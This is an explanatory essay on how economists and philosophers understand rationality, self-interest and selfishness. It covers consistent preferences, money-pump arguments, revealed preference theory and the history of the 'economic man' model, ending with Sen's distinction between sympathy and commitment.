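# Rationality, enlightened self-interest and selfishness: what economists and everyday speakers mean

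## Three questions behind the word "rational"

Economists and ordinary speakers often mean different things by "rational". In economic theory, a person is rational if their choices fit one consistent ranking of the options, and that ranking can favour anything, from money to revenge to the good of strangers. In everyday speech, and in much moral philosophy, a rational person also looks after their own future and does not give up a large later benefit for a small one today. Neither notion is the same as selfishness, though writers have often confused the three.

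Much of the confusion about the word "rational" comes from asking three questions at once. Are the person's choices consistent with one another? Whose good do they serve? How far ahead does the person look? Answering one question does not answer the others, as a small transaction in a shop shows.

### The refund

A customer brings back a kettle that she broke herself. The shopkeeper owes her nothing, and a refund would cost him £30 now. If he pays, she will bring him £5 of profit a year for ten years, starting next year. If he refuses, she will never come back. Economists usually discount later sums, but suppose for now that he values a pound the same whenever it arrives. Then the refund brings in £50, so he breaks even after six years and ends up £20 ahead.

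What the shopkeeper does depends on whose gain he cares about and how far ahead he looks. A myopic egoist cares only about his own gain this season. He would lose £30 and get nothing back in that time, so he refuses. A far-sighted egoist also cares only about his own gain, but he counts all ten years and pays because he will end up £20 better off. (If he learned that the customer would move away after five years, he would be spending £30 to get £25, and he would refuse.) A kind shopkeeper pays because the customer is short of money and £30 matters more to her than to him.

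A far-sighted egoist and a kind shopkeeper treat a returning customer the same way, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. Their behavior differs when the customer is a tourist who flies home tomorrow and will never buy anything again.

| Shopkeeper | Whose good counts | How far ahead he looks | Regular customer (£30 now, £50 later) | Tourist (£30 now, nothing later) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
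| Myopic egoist | His own | This season | Refuses | Refuses |
| Far-sighted egoist | His own | Ten years | Pays | Refuses |
| Kind shopkeeper | His own and the customer's | Ten years | Pays | Pays |

Kind people do not necessarily have foresight. A kind shopkeeper who thinks only of the customer in front of him may refund everyone until his shop goes out of business and he can no longer help anyone.

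All of these people can be consistent. Each can rank every pair of options without going round in a circle, which is roughly what economists require, and then choose the option he ranks highest. An inconsistent shopkeeper might prefer a refund to a credit note, a credit note to a refusal, and a refusal to a refund. Whichever he chose, he would prefer another option on the list. This fault has nothing to do with greed or short-sightedness, and a completely unselfish person could have it too.

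### Preference, utility and welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning somebody's ranking of one option against another. Economists disagree about whether a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause choices or only a pattern in those choices. Either way, they use the word more broadly than everyday speakers do. The kind shopkeeper might say that he would have preferred to keep the £30 but felt he ought to help. An economist would include that sense of obligation in his ranking, along with everything else that moved him, and conclude that he preferred to pay.

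In this theory, utility is a number that indicates an option's place in such a ranking. If the kind shopkeeper prefers paying the tourist to refusing her, we can represent his preference by assigning 2 to paying and 1 to refusing, or equally well 900 and minus 4. The numbers don't measure how pleased he is, and he isn't trying to collect utility.

Economists use "utility" both for a measure of a person's preferences and for the person's good. John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, argues that this double use has led both economists and philosophers into mistakes. An obvious one is to assume that whatever a person prefers must be better for that person, when the kind shopkeeper prefers an outcome that leaves him £30 poorer. A subtler one concerns risk. Economists often choose utility numbers so that the utility of a gamble equals the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.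 If those numbers also measured a person's good, one unit of good for certain would be as good for someone as an even chance of two units or none. Broome finds this implausible at first sight, since risk to one's good may itself be bad. He accepts that the assumption has a theoretical defence, but economists adopted it before they had that defence, and he suspects that their vocabulary had confused them.

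"Welfare" is a clearer term for how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three groups, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* does. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person, and not just because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires.

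Each account has a standard objection. Robert Nozick challenged hedonism by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as that of writing a great novel, without their actually writing one. Many people think it would be a mistake to plug in for life. Derek Parfit challenged the idea that satisfying more desires always makes a life better by imagining a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the drug then satisfies. Taking it would satisfy a great many more desires without obviously improving a person's life. Critics of objective lists call them élitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want it nor enjoy it. None of these objections is decisive, and economists favour the desire account partly for convenience, since pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people, whereas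 anyone can observe what people choose.

The tourist's refund shows why the choice of account matters. If welfare is the satisfaction of all of a person's desires, the kind shopkeeper benefits himself by giving away £30, simply because he wanted to give it. On that view, it is very hard to describe anyone as knowingly sacrificing their own good. Desire theorists can avoid this by counting only self-regarding desires, such as a desire for one's own pleasure, and excluding desires for other people's welfare. But then a person's welfare depends on only some of the desires that explain what the person does. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, it does not seem possible to tie preference tightly to both welfare and choice.

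### Self-interest, selfishness and egoism

A person's self-interest is what is good for that person. Selfishness is the fault of pursuing one's own gain while neglecting other people who have some claim to consideration. Going to the dentist serves one's self-interest, but nobody would call it selfish. The myopic egoist is selfish in an especially unprofitable way, since he neglects his own future as well as his customer. The far-sighted egoist practises enlightened self-interest, which Alexis de Tocqueville called "self-interest rightly understood". This means serving one's own long-run good, partly by treating others well because doing so benefits oneself. Whether he counts as selfish depends on whether we judge his act, which treats the regular customer well, or, as the tourist probably would, his motive, which is his own benefit and not hers.

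Pahman's (2020) survey, *Self-Interest in Six Dimensions*, found no shared definition of self-interest among economic writers from Bernard Mandeville onwards. Richard Whately, Frédéric Bastiat, Henry George and Friedrich Hayek all separated self-interest from selfishness. Ludwig von Mises and Gary Becker did not, although both thought self-interest compatible with altruism. The survey gives most of these writers only a few lines, and Pahman uses it to prepare the case for his own broad, morally neutral definition. Still, he has a fair point that two researchers who report findings about "self-interest" may have studied different things.

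"Egoism" can also refer either to a description of people or to a standard for judging them. These definitions follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002). Psychological egoism is the descriptive claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare. Ethical egoism is the claim that a person morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, doing it maximises their self-interest. Rational egoism drops the word "morally" and makes the same claim about what a person has reason to do in general.

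Psychological egoism has difficulty explaining why a soldier would throw himself on a grenade to save the people around him. A defender can reply that the soldier did what he most wanted to do, and so pursued his own interest. But if "self-interest" covers the satisfaction of every desire, the claim is trivially true, because no possible behaviour could count against it. This reading also erases a distinction that everybody draws. A soldier who pushes a comrade onto the grenade to save himself also does what he most wants, so the two men would count as equally selfish. A more modest position, which Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism, can accommodate the first soldier's sacrifice. It holds that people act unselfishly only rarely, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when the beneficiaries are family, friends or favourite causes.

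Rational egoism comes closest to the everyday picture of the sensible person. Yet a rational egoist would criticise not only the myopic shopkeeper for turning away the regular customer, but also the kind one for paying the tourist (unless the warm feeling is worth £30 to him). An economist who checks only for consistency would criticise neither.

Caring only about oneself also does not settle how far ahead to look. Parfit contrasted rational egoism with the present-aim theory, on which a person has most reason to do whatever best satisfies the desires they have now. Suppose someone will want a good pension in old age but has no interest in it today. According to rational egoism, he should start paying in if this makes his life go better as a whole, but according to the present-aim theory he need not, even if all the desires he has ever had concern only himself.

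### Coherent attitudes and good reasons

Philosophers distinguish structural from substantive rationality, which helps to locate the disagreement between economists and everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) uses "structural rationality" for attitudes that fit together. Someone who intends to buy groceries today, believes that this requires getting on the bike now, and does not intend to get on the bike is structurally irrational. An observer can see this without knowing whether the groceries are worth having. Substantive rationality is usually understood as responding properly to good reasons. Someone who bets their life savings on a horse race may have coherent attitudes, but can be called substantively irrational because there are strong reasons not to make the bet.

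Suppose the shopkeeper intends to keep his regular customer for ten years, believes that only a refund will keep her, and does not intend to pay it. He is structurally irrational, and he could become coherent by changing any one of those attitudes. The true myopic egoist is not incoherent in this way, because he never aimed to keep her. If something is wrong with him, it must be substantive, because he has good reason to care about the £50 and fails to respond to it. This is usually what people mean when they call such a man irrational. The economist's test of consistent preference is structural, so an economist and an everyday speaker can reach opposite verdicts on the same refusal without disagreeing about any fact.

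Philosophers disagree about whether both properties should be called "rationality". Some, including Broome, use the word only for coherence. In one of Broome's cases, Lois is about to eat a piece of fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat it, but she doesn't know it is there, and it would be odd to call her irrational for eating the fish. The usual reply is that substantive rationality involves only the reasons that a person's evidence makes available. That seems right for the shop as well. If the regular customer is secretly about to emigrate, the far-sighted egoist loses his £30 without having been irrational. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, also think that this kind of evidence-relative account is the most promising one for substantive rationality, but they deny that structural rationality consists in responding to reasons of any kind.

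The grocery trip gives some support to distinguishing coherence from responding to reasons. Suppose the person's reasons permit the trip without requiring it. Then intending to go, believing that going requires the bike, and not intending to get on the bike are each acceptable, but together they are incoherent. Philosophers who want to explain coherence in terms of reasons have answers, for instance that adopting an intention changes what one has reason to do next, but the example is awkward for them.

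### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

So far the shopkeeper's result has depended mainly on his own choice. When the outcome depends on two people's choices, each can pursue their own good without error and both can still end up worse off. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the Rand Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists to follow. Two suspects in separate cells must each decide whether to stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect).

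The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* describes the game using points instead of prison terms, and more points are better. Row's points come first in each cell below.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gets Row more in both cases, so Row doesn't need to guess what Column will do, or even know what Column wants. Column is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

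When the players meet only once and nothing comes afterwards, a far-sighted egoist defects just as a short-sighted one does, even though both players can see where their reasoning leads. Repeated play may change this. Ordinary trade can also take the one-shot form. A shopkeeper can sell a tourist a sound kettle or a faulty one, the tourist can pay with good notes or forged ones, and neither will find out until the tourist is home.

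Caring about the other player helps if the concern is strong enough. Suppose each player values the other's points as highly as their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 5 + 0 = 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 5 = 5 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperation is therefore better whatever the other player does. The same is true if each player values the other's points at anything above two-thirds of their own. Below two-thirds, a player facing a cooperator still does better to defect.

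Unselfish people can face the dilemma too. Once the players care about each other in this way, the points in the table no longer represent their preferences, and they are playing a different game. But if the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 are utilities, they already reflect everything the players care about, and the argument for defecting holds whatever that is. For example, two charities with different causes and the same pool of donors might each do best by spending heavily on advertising, whatever the other does, yet both end up with less to give away than if neither had advertised.

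## Economic rationality as consistent preference

Utilities can reflect everything two charities care about only if each charity's preferences form a consistent ranking. Economists define consistency with two axioms, completeness and transitivity.

### The axioms

Write x ≽ y for "this person prefers x to y or is indifferent between them", which economists call weak preference. If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, the person strictly prefers x. If both hold, the person is indifferent. The axioms cover any options x, y and z:

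- Completeness: x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both).
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

Completeness requires a person to rank any two options, though he may rank them equal. If a shopkeeper is indifferent between giving a refund and giving a credit note, a penny's difference in cost should decide his choice. If he can't compare them, a penny may make no difference. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, like those the inconsistent shopkeeper had among the three options.

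An economist can't predict what anyone will do from these two axioms alone. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues that economists also rely on three assumptions that they seldom state as axioms. Context independence means that whether the shopkeeper prefers a refund to a refusal doesn't depend on what else he could offer. Stability means that his ranking stays much the same over the period the economist is studying. Choice determination means that he never takes one option when he knows he could have another that he prefers.

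Choice determination explains why economists count a sense of duty as part of a preference. If duty could change what the shopkeeper did without changing his ranking, an economist who knew his ranking, beliefs and constraints still couldn't predict his choice. Hausman accepts that real people meet these assumptions only roughly. Nobody has compared every possible option, though someone choosing from a shortlist of four cars may come fairly close.

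### What the utility numbers represent

The ordinal representation theorem connects the axioms to utility. A person's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive if and only if we can give each option x a number u(x) such that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Infinite sets need further technical conditions.

Suppose a shopkeeper ranks a refund above a credit note and a credit note above a refusal. Here are two sets of utility numbers for him.

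| Option | First set | Second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | 3 | 1,000 |
| Credit note | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 |

Only the order of the numbers matters, so the large gap in the second set doesn't mean that he cares enormously about giving a refund. Gaps between utilities are meaningful only when economists include gambles among the options and add further axioms about risk.

The first set also shows why the theorem holds for a finite list. Each option's score can be the number of options that the person weakly prefers it to, including itself. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x gets a point for every option that y does, so its score is at least as high. If the preference is strict, x's score is higher, because x also gets a point for itself and y gets no point for x. The circular shopkeeper has no utility function, because the refund would need a higher number than the credit note,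 the credit note a higher number than the refusal, and the refusal a higher number than the refund.

### The money pump

The usual argument that circular preferences are irrational is that they leave a person open to exploitation. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example set in 1955. A candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could also give her an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). When the posts are one rank apart, she cares more about prestige than about $500, so she prefers A to B and B to C. Between A and C, she cares more about the extra $1,000, so she prefers C. She pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

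The main objection is that she could foresee this loss. Suppose she knows that the dean will make these three offers and will stop if she turns one down. She can reason backwards from the last one. If she ever holds B, she will pay to get A, so accepting the second offer means finishing with A and $60 poorer. She would rather keep C and be $20 poorer, so she will refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore a chance to get C for $20, which she thinks is a good price. She accepts it and makes no further trades.

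People who plan ahead can avoid this pump, but not all pumps. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes one that still works on them because the exploiter repeats rejected offers. Gustafsson sees a weakness in such pumps, which require the victim to keep trusting that she will choose rationally in future even after she has chosen irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz returned to the problem in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), and Gustafsson's book includes a version in which the victim pays at the start.

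Suppose the candidate holds A, and the dean offers to leave her alone for $20. He tells her that if she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and that if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C at no charge and then stop. She would accept the last offer because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with C, and since she prefers B to C, she would accept B. So her choice at the start is between A less $20 and B. She prefers A to B by more than $20, and she pays. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but she knows that with her preferences she would accept one of the later ones.

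Some philosophers reply that she could resolve to refuse every offer and keep to that plan. But at the last offer she would rather have C than A. Gustafsson argues that if her preferences cover everything she cares about, keeping to the plan means acting against them. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer prefers C to A, she escapes the dean only because her preferences are no longer cyclic. If she also cares about keeping resolutions for its own sake, "A" was an incomplete description of what she would get by refusing.

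Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if, in even one possible situation, they would force a person to pay knowingly for something she could have kept for free. His argument therefore doesn't depend on how common corrupt deans are. Someone who thinks that irrationality has to do damage in real life can reject this assumption. The victim doesn't have to be selfish, since what she gives up can be anything she cares about. A kind shopkeeper with circular preferences among three charities could waste money that he wanted to give them.

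Transitivity also forbids some patterns that contain no cycle of strict preference. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump doesn't cover these. For example, a coffee drinker might be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because he can't taste the difference. But he can taste the difference between one and three, and he prefers three. This violates transitivity because he weakly prefers one lump to two and two to three, but not one to three. The classic pump doesn't work on him because he won't pay to swap cups that taste the same to him.

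Gustafsson gets round this by offering him gambles. The gambles could be three tickets, each for a cup of coffee in which the amount of sugar depends on the colour of a ball drawn from a bag.

| | Red | White | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket 1 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Ticket 2 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |
| Ticket 3 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |

If the colour is red or white, he is indifferent between the cups that tickets 1 and 2 give him, but if it is blue, ticket 1 gives him the cup he prefers, so it seems he should prefer ticket 1. By the same reasoning, he should prefer ticket 2 to ticket 3, and ticket 3 to ticket 1. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the money pump works on him. If the colours are equally likely, he will pay to swap between tickets with identical odds. The extra assumption is a dominance principle, under which a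 gamble is better if it turns out better in some possible event and worse in none.

Completeness is harder to defend with money pumps. Suppose someone can't rank an apple against an orange, even if the apple costs him a penny. He swaps his apple for an orange, then pays a penny to swap back. Neither swap goes against his preferences, yet he ends up with the same apple and a penny less. But he didn't have to accept either swap. He may well stop at the orange, and then the exploiter has gained only a different piece of fruit. Gustafsson tries to repair the argument by assuming that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice, an assumption that the argument against cyclic preferences doesn't need.

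### Consistently seeking pain

Suppose a man prefers a broken arm to a sprained wrist and a sprained wrist to good health. His ranking of the three is complete and transitive, so the numbers 3, 2 and 1 can represent it, and no one can drain his money by leading him through a cycle of trades. If he breaks his arm on purpose, he has maximised utility. An economist can't call him irrational on the basis of the axioms alone. To exclude him, economists have to add a separate assumption about what people want, as they do when they assume that people prefer more goods to fewer.

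Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine that we could measure happiness perfectly and found someone who, because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb, always chose what made him least happy. Unlike the man with the broken arm, he doesn't want what he chooses. Yet his choices still fit a consistent ranking, which is the reverse of his real one. Rubinstein and Salant think it would be absurd to treat the ranking that fits his choices as a guide to his well-being.

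"She maximises utility" therefore means only that she chose an option she ranked no lower than any other available to her. She need not have been pursuing satisfaction or her own gain. The kind shopkeeper, for example, maximises utility when he gives the tourist £30. The economist Amartya Sen objected to colleagues who made self-interest part of the definition of choice, and the philosopher David Hume denied that reason could condemn a desire, but the axioms alone settle neither issue.

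### Patterns of choice or states of mind

The man who minimises his own happiness makes choices that imply a different ranking of his options from the one in his mind. Economists and philosophers disagree about which ranking is his preference.

Many economists would identify a person's preferences from his behaviour. Their view, revealed preference theory, goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 wanted to rid economics of utility because nobody seemed able to measure it. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates the research programme that followed from the claim that preferences are nothing but patterns in choices. The programme gave economists useful methods for estimating utility functions from choices, and only the claim is controversial among philosophers.

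Economists can state a test of consistency in terms of choices alone. If a person picks an option from a large menu, she must also pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it. Rubinstein and Salant note that when someone picks exactly one option from each possible menu, her choices fit some preference ranking if and only if they pass this test. A person can follow a systematic method and still fail. Suppose a traveller first strikes out any hotel that costs more than another with more stars, then applies some complicated rule to the rest. Given hotels 1 and 2, she picks hotel 2. When hotel 3 is added, which is cheaper than hotel 2 and has more stars, she strikes out hotel 2 and picks hotel 1. She fails the test because she picks hotel 1 from the menu of three but not from the smaller menu of hotels 1 and 2.

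According to Beck, two objections have led most philosophers of economics to reject the behavioural view of preference. The first is that choices reveal preferences only to somebody who knows what the chooser believes. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado, an economist who infers that he prefers wasabi will predict his next meal badly. The second is that the view makes economists' explanations of choices circular. Economists often say that a diner ordered the falafel because she preferred it, but this explains nothing if her preference just is her ordering it.

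*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) concedes part of the first objection, that economists must describe the options in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs. Sam, for example, chose something he took to be avocado. But Thoma argues that beliefs are needed only to describe the options, and that preference can still be a pattern of choice among them. In response to the falafel problem, Vredenburgh (2019) argues in *A Unificationist Defence of Revealed Preferences* that economists can explain choices by showing that many of them fit one pattern, without citing the cause of any of them.

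Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues against the view that preferences are mental states. Someone drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one ranking, an economist must use finely described options such as "coffee on a day with no important meeting". She probably didn't have that description in mind on Monday, when she just wanted coffee. If preferences were mental states, Thoma argues, economists could apply their theory only to people who had formed such detailed attitudes. Treating preferences as patterns of choice lets the theory cover anyone who chooses consistently, whether from habit or after long thought, and even rats and pigeons.

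Hausman takes the opposite view. He defines a preference as a "total subjective comparative evaluation", meaning that a person ranks options, as she understands them, by everything she considers relevant. She may do this carelessly or on a whim. In reply to Thoma, he points out that actual choices are no more finely described than everyday desires. Observers saw only that she chose coffee one day and tea the next, and a sore throat may change the pattern again next week. Whichever view of preference economists take, they idealise when they attribute a context-independent ranking to her. Appealing to what she *would* choose between options she has never faced does not avoid mental preferences, according to Hausman, because a disposition to choose coffee if she believed it was on offer is already a mental preference.

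Games are also a problem for the behavioural view. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but neither chooses between those outcomes, because neither controls what the other does. Rubinstein and Salant make this point with a coordination game in which both players prefer one stable outcome to another, but no choice in the game reveals that preference.

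Beck, writing in *Ergo*, which had published Thoma's 2021 paper, criticizes Thoma's method for describing options. Thoma wants economists to include a feature, such as the meeting, whenever the person would choose differently if she believed it was absent. Beck asks why the feature would make a difference. The obvious answer is that the person's preferences are sensitive to it, in which case the economist is using information about her motives without calling it that. A defender of Thoma could reply that an economist can find out that meetings matter by comparing days with and without them, and needs no theory of motives. This seems right as long as there are enough days to compare. But if the economist has seen her only on days without meetings, "She always prefers coffee" fits every observation and is still wrong about her, and the economist can't say that it is wrong without talking about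 what she is disposed to do.

The behavioural view also has less of an advantage in generality than Thoma suggests. Beck proposes that a preference could be whatever internal state steers a person's choices, even if the person is unaware of most of it and economists don't know how it works. Choices are often the only evidence economists have, but this matters little, because economists can use them as evidence about minds. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, make the comparison with archaeologists, who dig up pots and pans to learn how people lived. On balance the critics seem to have the better case, though neither side doubts that a consistent person could prefer pain, or the good of strangers.

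### Redescribing the options

If an economist may redescribe "coffee" as "coffee on a day with no important meeting", perhaps any choices can be redescribed so that they look consistent. In a well-known example from Sen, a guest who chooses first from three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but when there are only the small and middle slices, he takes the small one. He fails the test about smaller menus because he is being polite and doesn't want to take the largest slice. On the first occasion, taking the middle slice left a larger one for the next guest, but on the second it would have left only a smaller one. If we count these as different options, the inconsistency disappears.

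That seems fair to the guest, but Baccelli and Mongin (2021) object in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that he now passes the test trivially. The two menus no longer share any options, so there is nothing to compare.

We can make the job candidate's choices consistent in the same way, by treating "A when I could have had B" and "A when I could have had C" as different options and splitting B and C likewise. She now has six options instead of three, and her choices compare them only in three separate pairs, so they no longer form a cycle. We can do this for anyone: if we add the date and the full menu to the description of every option, nobody ever faces the same option twice, and no choice can conflict with another. With unlimited redescription, then, calling someone rational doesn't rule out anything they might do.

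The usual reply is that redescription needs limits. Gustafsson considers someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only two choices, because refusing the mountain would make him a coward. It seems reasonable to treat staying at home as a different option when it is cowardly. Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if a rational person would have to be indifferent between them. A rational person can care about being a coward, so staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from ordinary staying at home. But he thinks the candidate cannot rationally care, for its own sake, about whether she is being money pumped. Once she can no longer have A for free, the lost chance is a sunk cost, so "A less $20, when I could have had A for free" is the same outcome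 as A less $20.

This rule blocks the candidate's escape only because it includes a view about what people may reasonably care about. Gustafsson admits this and calls it a departure from a purely formal approach to decision theory. The view is open to dispute, since many people hate being exploited even when they lose very little.

Beck describes a different kind of limit, proposed by Roberto Fumagalli, that avoids judging what people care about. Under this proposal, economists may include a feature in the description of an option only if they can show that the person's preferences track it. This stops an economist from inventing a concern with politeness to save a theory. But it makes consistency partly a question of psychology, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that preferences are only patterns of choice. And a candidate who sincerely cares about which contract she is turning down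 would still count as consistent, however silly her concern.

Baccelli and Mongin doubt that general rules for telling options apart will solve the problem. They would rather ask, case by case, whether a redescription leads to a worked-out theory. One of their cases is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953, with prizes in millions of francs:

- 100 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing.
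- An 11% chance of 100, or a 10% chance of 500, with nothing otherwise.

Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 in the second. This combination violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. After 0.89 × u(100) is subtracted from both sides of the first comparison, choosing the certain 100 implies that 0.11 × u(100) is greater than 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0). Choosing the 10% chance of 500 in the second implies that 0.11 × u(100) is less than the same sum.

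A defender of the theory could redescribe the unlucky result of the first gamble as "nothing, plus regret at having turned down a certain fortune". Baccelli and Mongin developed this idea using existing theories of regret and disappointment. They found that they could keep the axiom that Allais had challenged or reproduce his choices, but not both. They conclude that one must eventually decide whether the axiom or the choices are rational, however the outcomes are described.

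So an economist who wants to criticise anyone's choices as inconsistent needs a view of which differences between options count, based on psychology or on what is worth caring about. That view can be minimal. Under Gustafsson's rule, a person may treat pain and the absence of pain as different outcomes, but the rule doesn't settle which to prefer, so the man who wants a broken arm still counts as consistent.

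## Economic man and the assumption of self-interest

An economist who knows only that people are consistent can predict very little about them, because people can be consistent in wanting almost anything, even a broken arm. To forecast prices or wages, economists also have to assume something about what people want, and they have usually assumed that people want gains for themselves. "Economic man", or *homo economicus*, is the model person who is both consistent and self-interested.

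### Mill's wealth-seeker

John Stuart Mill described the model in an 1836 essay on the definition of political economy, the older name for economics. He wrote that political economy deals with man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge how to get it. He called this "an arbitrary definition of man" and added that no economist had ever been so absurd as to think that real people were like that. He used the definition because many motives act on people at once, and he thought an economist should work out the effect of each one alone before combining them. Where people mainly pursue wealth, as in business, an economist could get a roughly correct answer by considering only that motive, but elsewhere had to allow for others.

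Mill left concern for other people out of his description of the wealth-seeker, but he included short-sightedness. He gave the wealth-seeker two motives that constantly oppose the desire for wealth: a dislike of work and a wish to enjoy expensive pleasures now. A man who spends all his wages over the weekend fits this description quite well.

The name "economic man" came from Mill's critics. C. S. Devas complained in 1883 that Mill had examined only the "Homo oeconomicus, or dollar-hunting animal". That description sounds like a theory of human nature, which Mill had said he wasn't offering.

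### Edgeworth's first principle

Francis Edgeworth, one of the first economists to rely heavily on mathematics, based his *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) on what he called the first principle of economics: "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". But Sen points out in *Rational Fools* (1977) that Edgeworth didn't believe this of people in general. He thought the real man of his century was "for the most part an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian", someone who gave some weight to the general happiness. Edgeworth applied the principle to war and trade, where he thought moral feelings had little force compared with self-interest.

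Edgeworth wanted to know how far people promote the general good when each pursues only their own, a question Herbert Spencer and Henry Sidgwick were also discussing. His answer used what economists now call the core. An outcome is in the core if no group, from a single person to everybody, could do better by trading only among themselves. Edgeworth showed that, under certain general assumptions, every equilibrium of a competitive market is in the core. He also showed that as the number of traders of each type grows, the core shrinks towards the set of those equilibria.

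This result concerns what egoists would achieve if there were any, so evidence of real people's generosity can't refute it. It is also weaker than it may seem. An outcome can be in the core even if someone who comes to market with nothing to sell leaves with nothing, because nobody would gain by forming a group with him. Edgeworth himself thought competition needed arbitration to reach the greatest total utility.

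Sen objects that Edgeworth defended the assumption of egoism in trade by rejecting utilitarianism, or concern for everyone's happiness, as if it were the only alternative. People also act for their families, friends, colleagues and social class. A worker who refuses to undercut her colleagues' wages is neither an egoist nor a utilitarian, and loyalties like hers affect contracts, where Edgeworth wanted to assume egoism.

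Later economists kept assuming self-interest because they were still asking whether self-interested people could produce an orderly economy. In their 1971 textbook on competitive markets, Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn remarked that common sense suggests an economy run on individual greed would be chaotic. Economists since Adam Smith had claimed that prices could produce order instead, and Arrow and Hahn wanted to know whether this "could be true". Because their question assumed self-interest, their answer couldn't show how self-interested people actually are.

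Economists could often have made a weaker assumption than self-interest. Philip Wicksteed argued in 1910 that the only defining feature of a business deal is that neither side is acting for the other's benefit. He called this "non-tuism", from the Latin for "you". A trustee who haggles over land, for example, may be acting entirely for the orphans whose money he looks after.

### Egoism made true by definition

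It is also possible to arrive at egoism without making any claim about markets. Unless your choices are inconsistent, a revealed preference theorist can describe you as maximising your own utility, even if you are, in Sen's words, "a raving altruist or a class conscious militant". Anyone who then reads "your own utility" as "your own interest" will conclude that you are selfish, without having learned anything about your motives.

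The argument that people are selfish by definition is older than the theory of revealed preference. Joseph Butler preached against a version of it in sermons he published in 1726. Sen compares the two ways of defending the assumption of egoism to tax avoidance and tax evasion. Arrow and Hahn avoid the question of whether real people are selfish, because they never need to ask it. The argument from definitions is closer to evasion, because people who use it claim to have answered the question.

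### Sympathy and commitment

To show that the question was still open, Sen needed cases in which people choose something that is worse for them. Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, quotes Sen's best-known example in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012). Sen calls your concern sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, and commitment if knowing doesn't make you feel worse off but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

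Sympathy makes another person's welfare part of your own, so you can act on it while still pursuing your own welfare. Sen therefore counts sympathetic action as egoistic in an important sense. He defines commitment, in its narrow form, as choosing an act that you expect to leave you worse off than another act open to you. Miscalculation doesn't count, so a man who unexpectedly loses his savings on a bad investment hasn't shown commitment.

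Sen also tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A invites boy B to choose, and B takes the large apple. When A protests that this is unfair, B asks which apple he would have taken. A says the small one, and B replies that A has nothing to complain about, since he got it. If A would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because B's pleasure mattered so much to him, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment, even though it left him worse off. But A could also be angry simply because B was rude, so the story illustrates the distinction between sympathy and commitment without proving A's motive.

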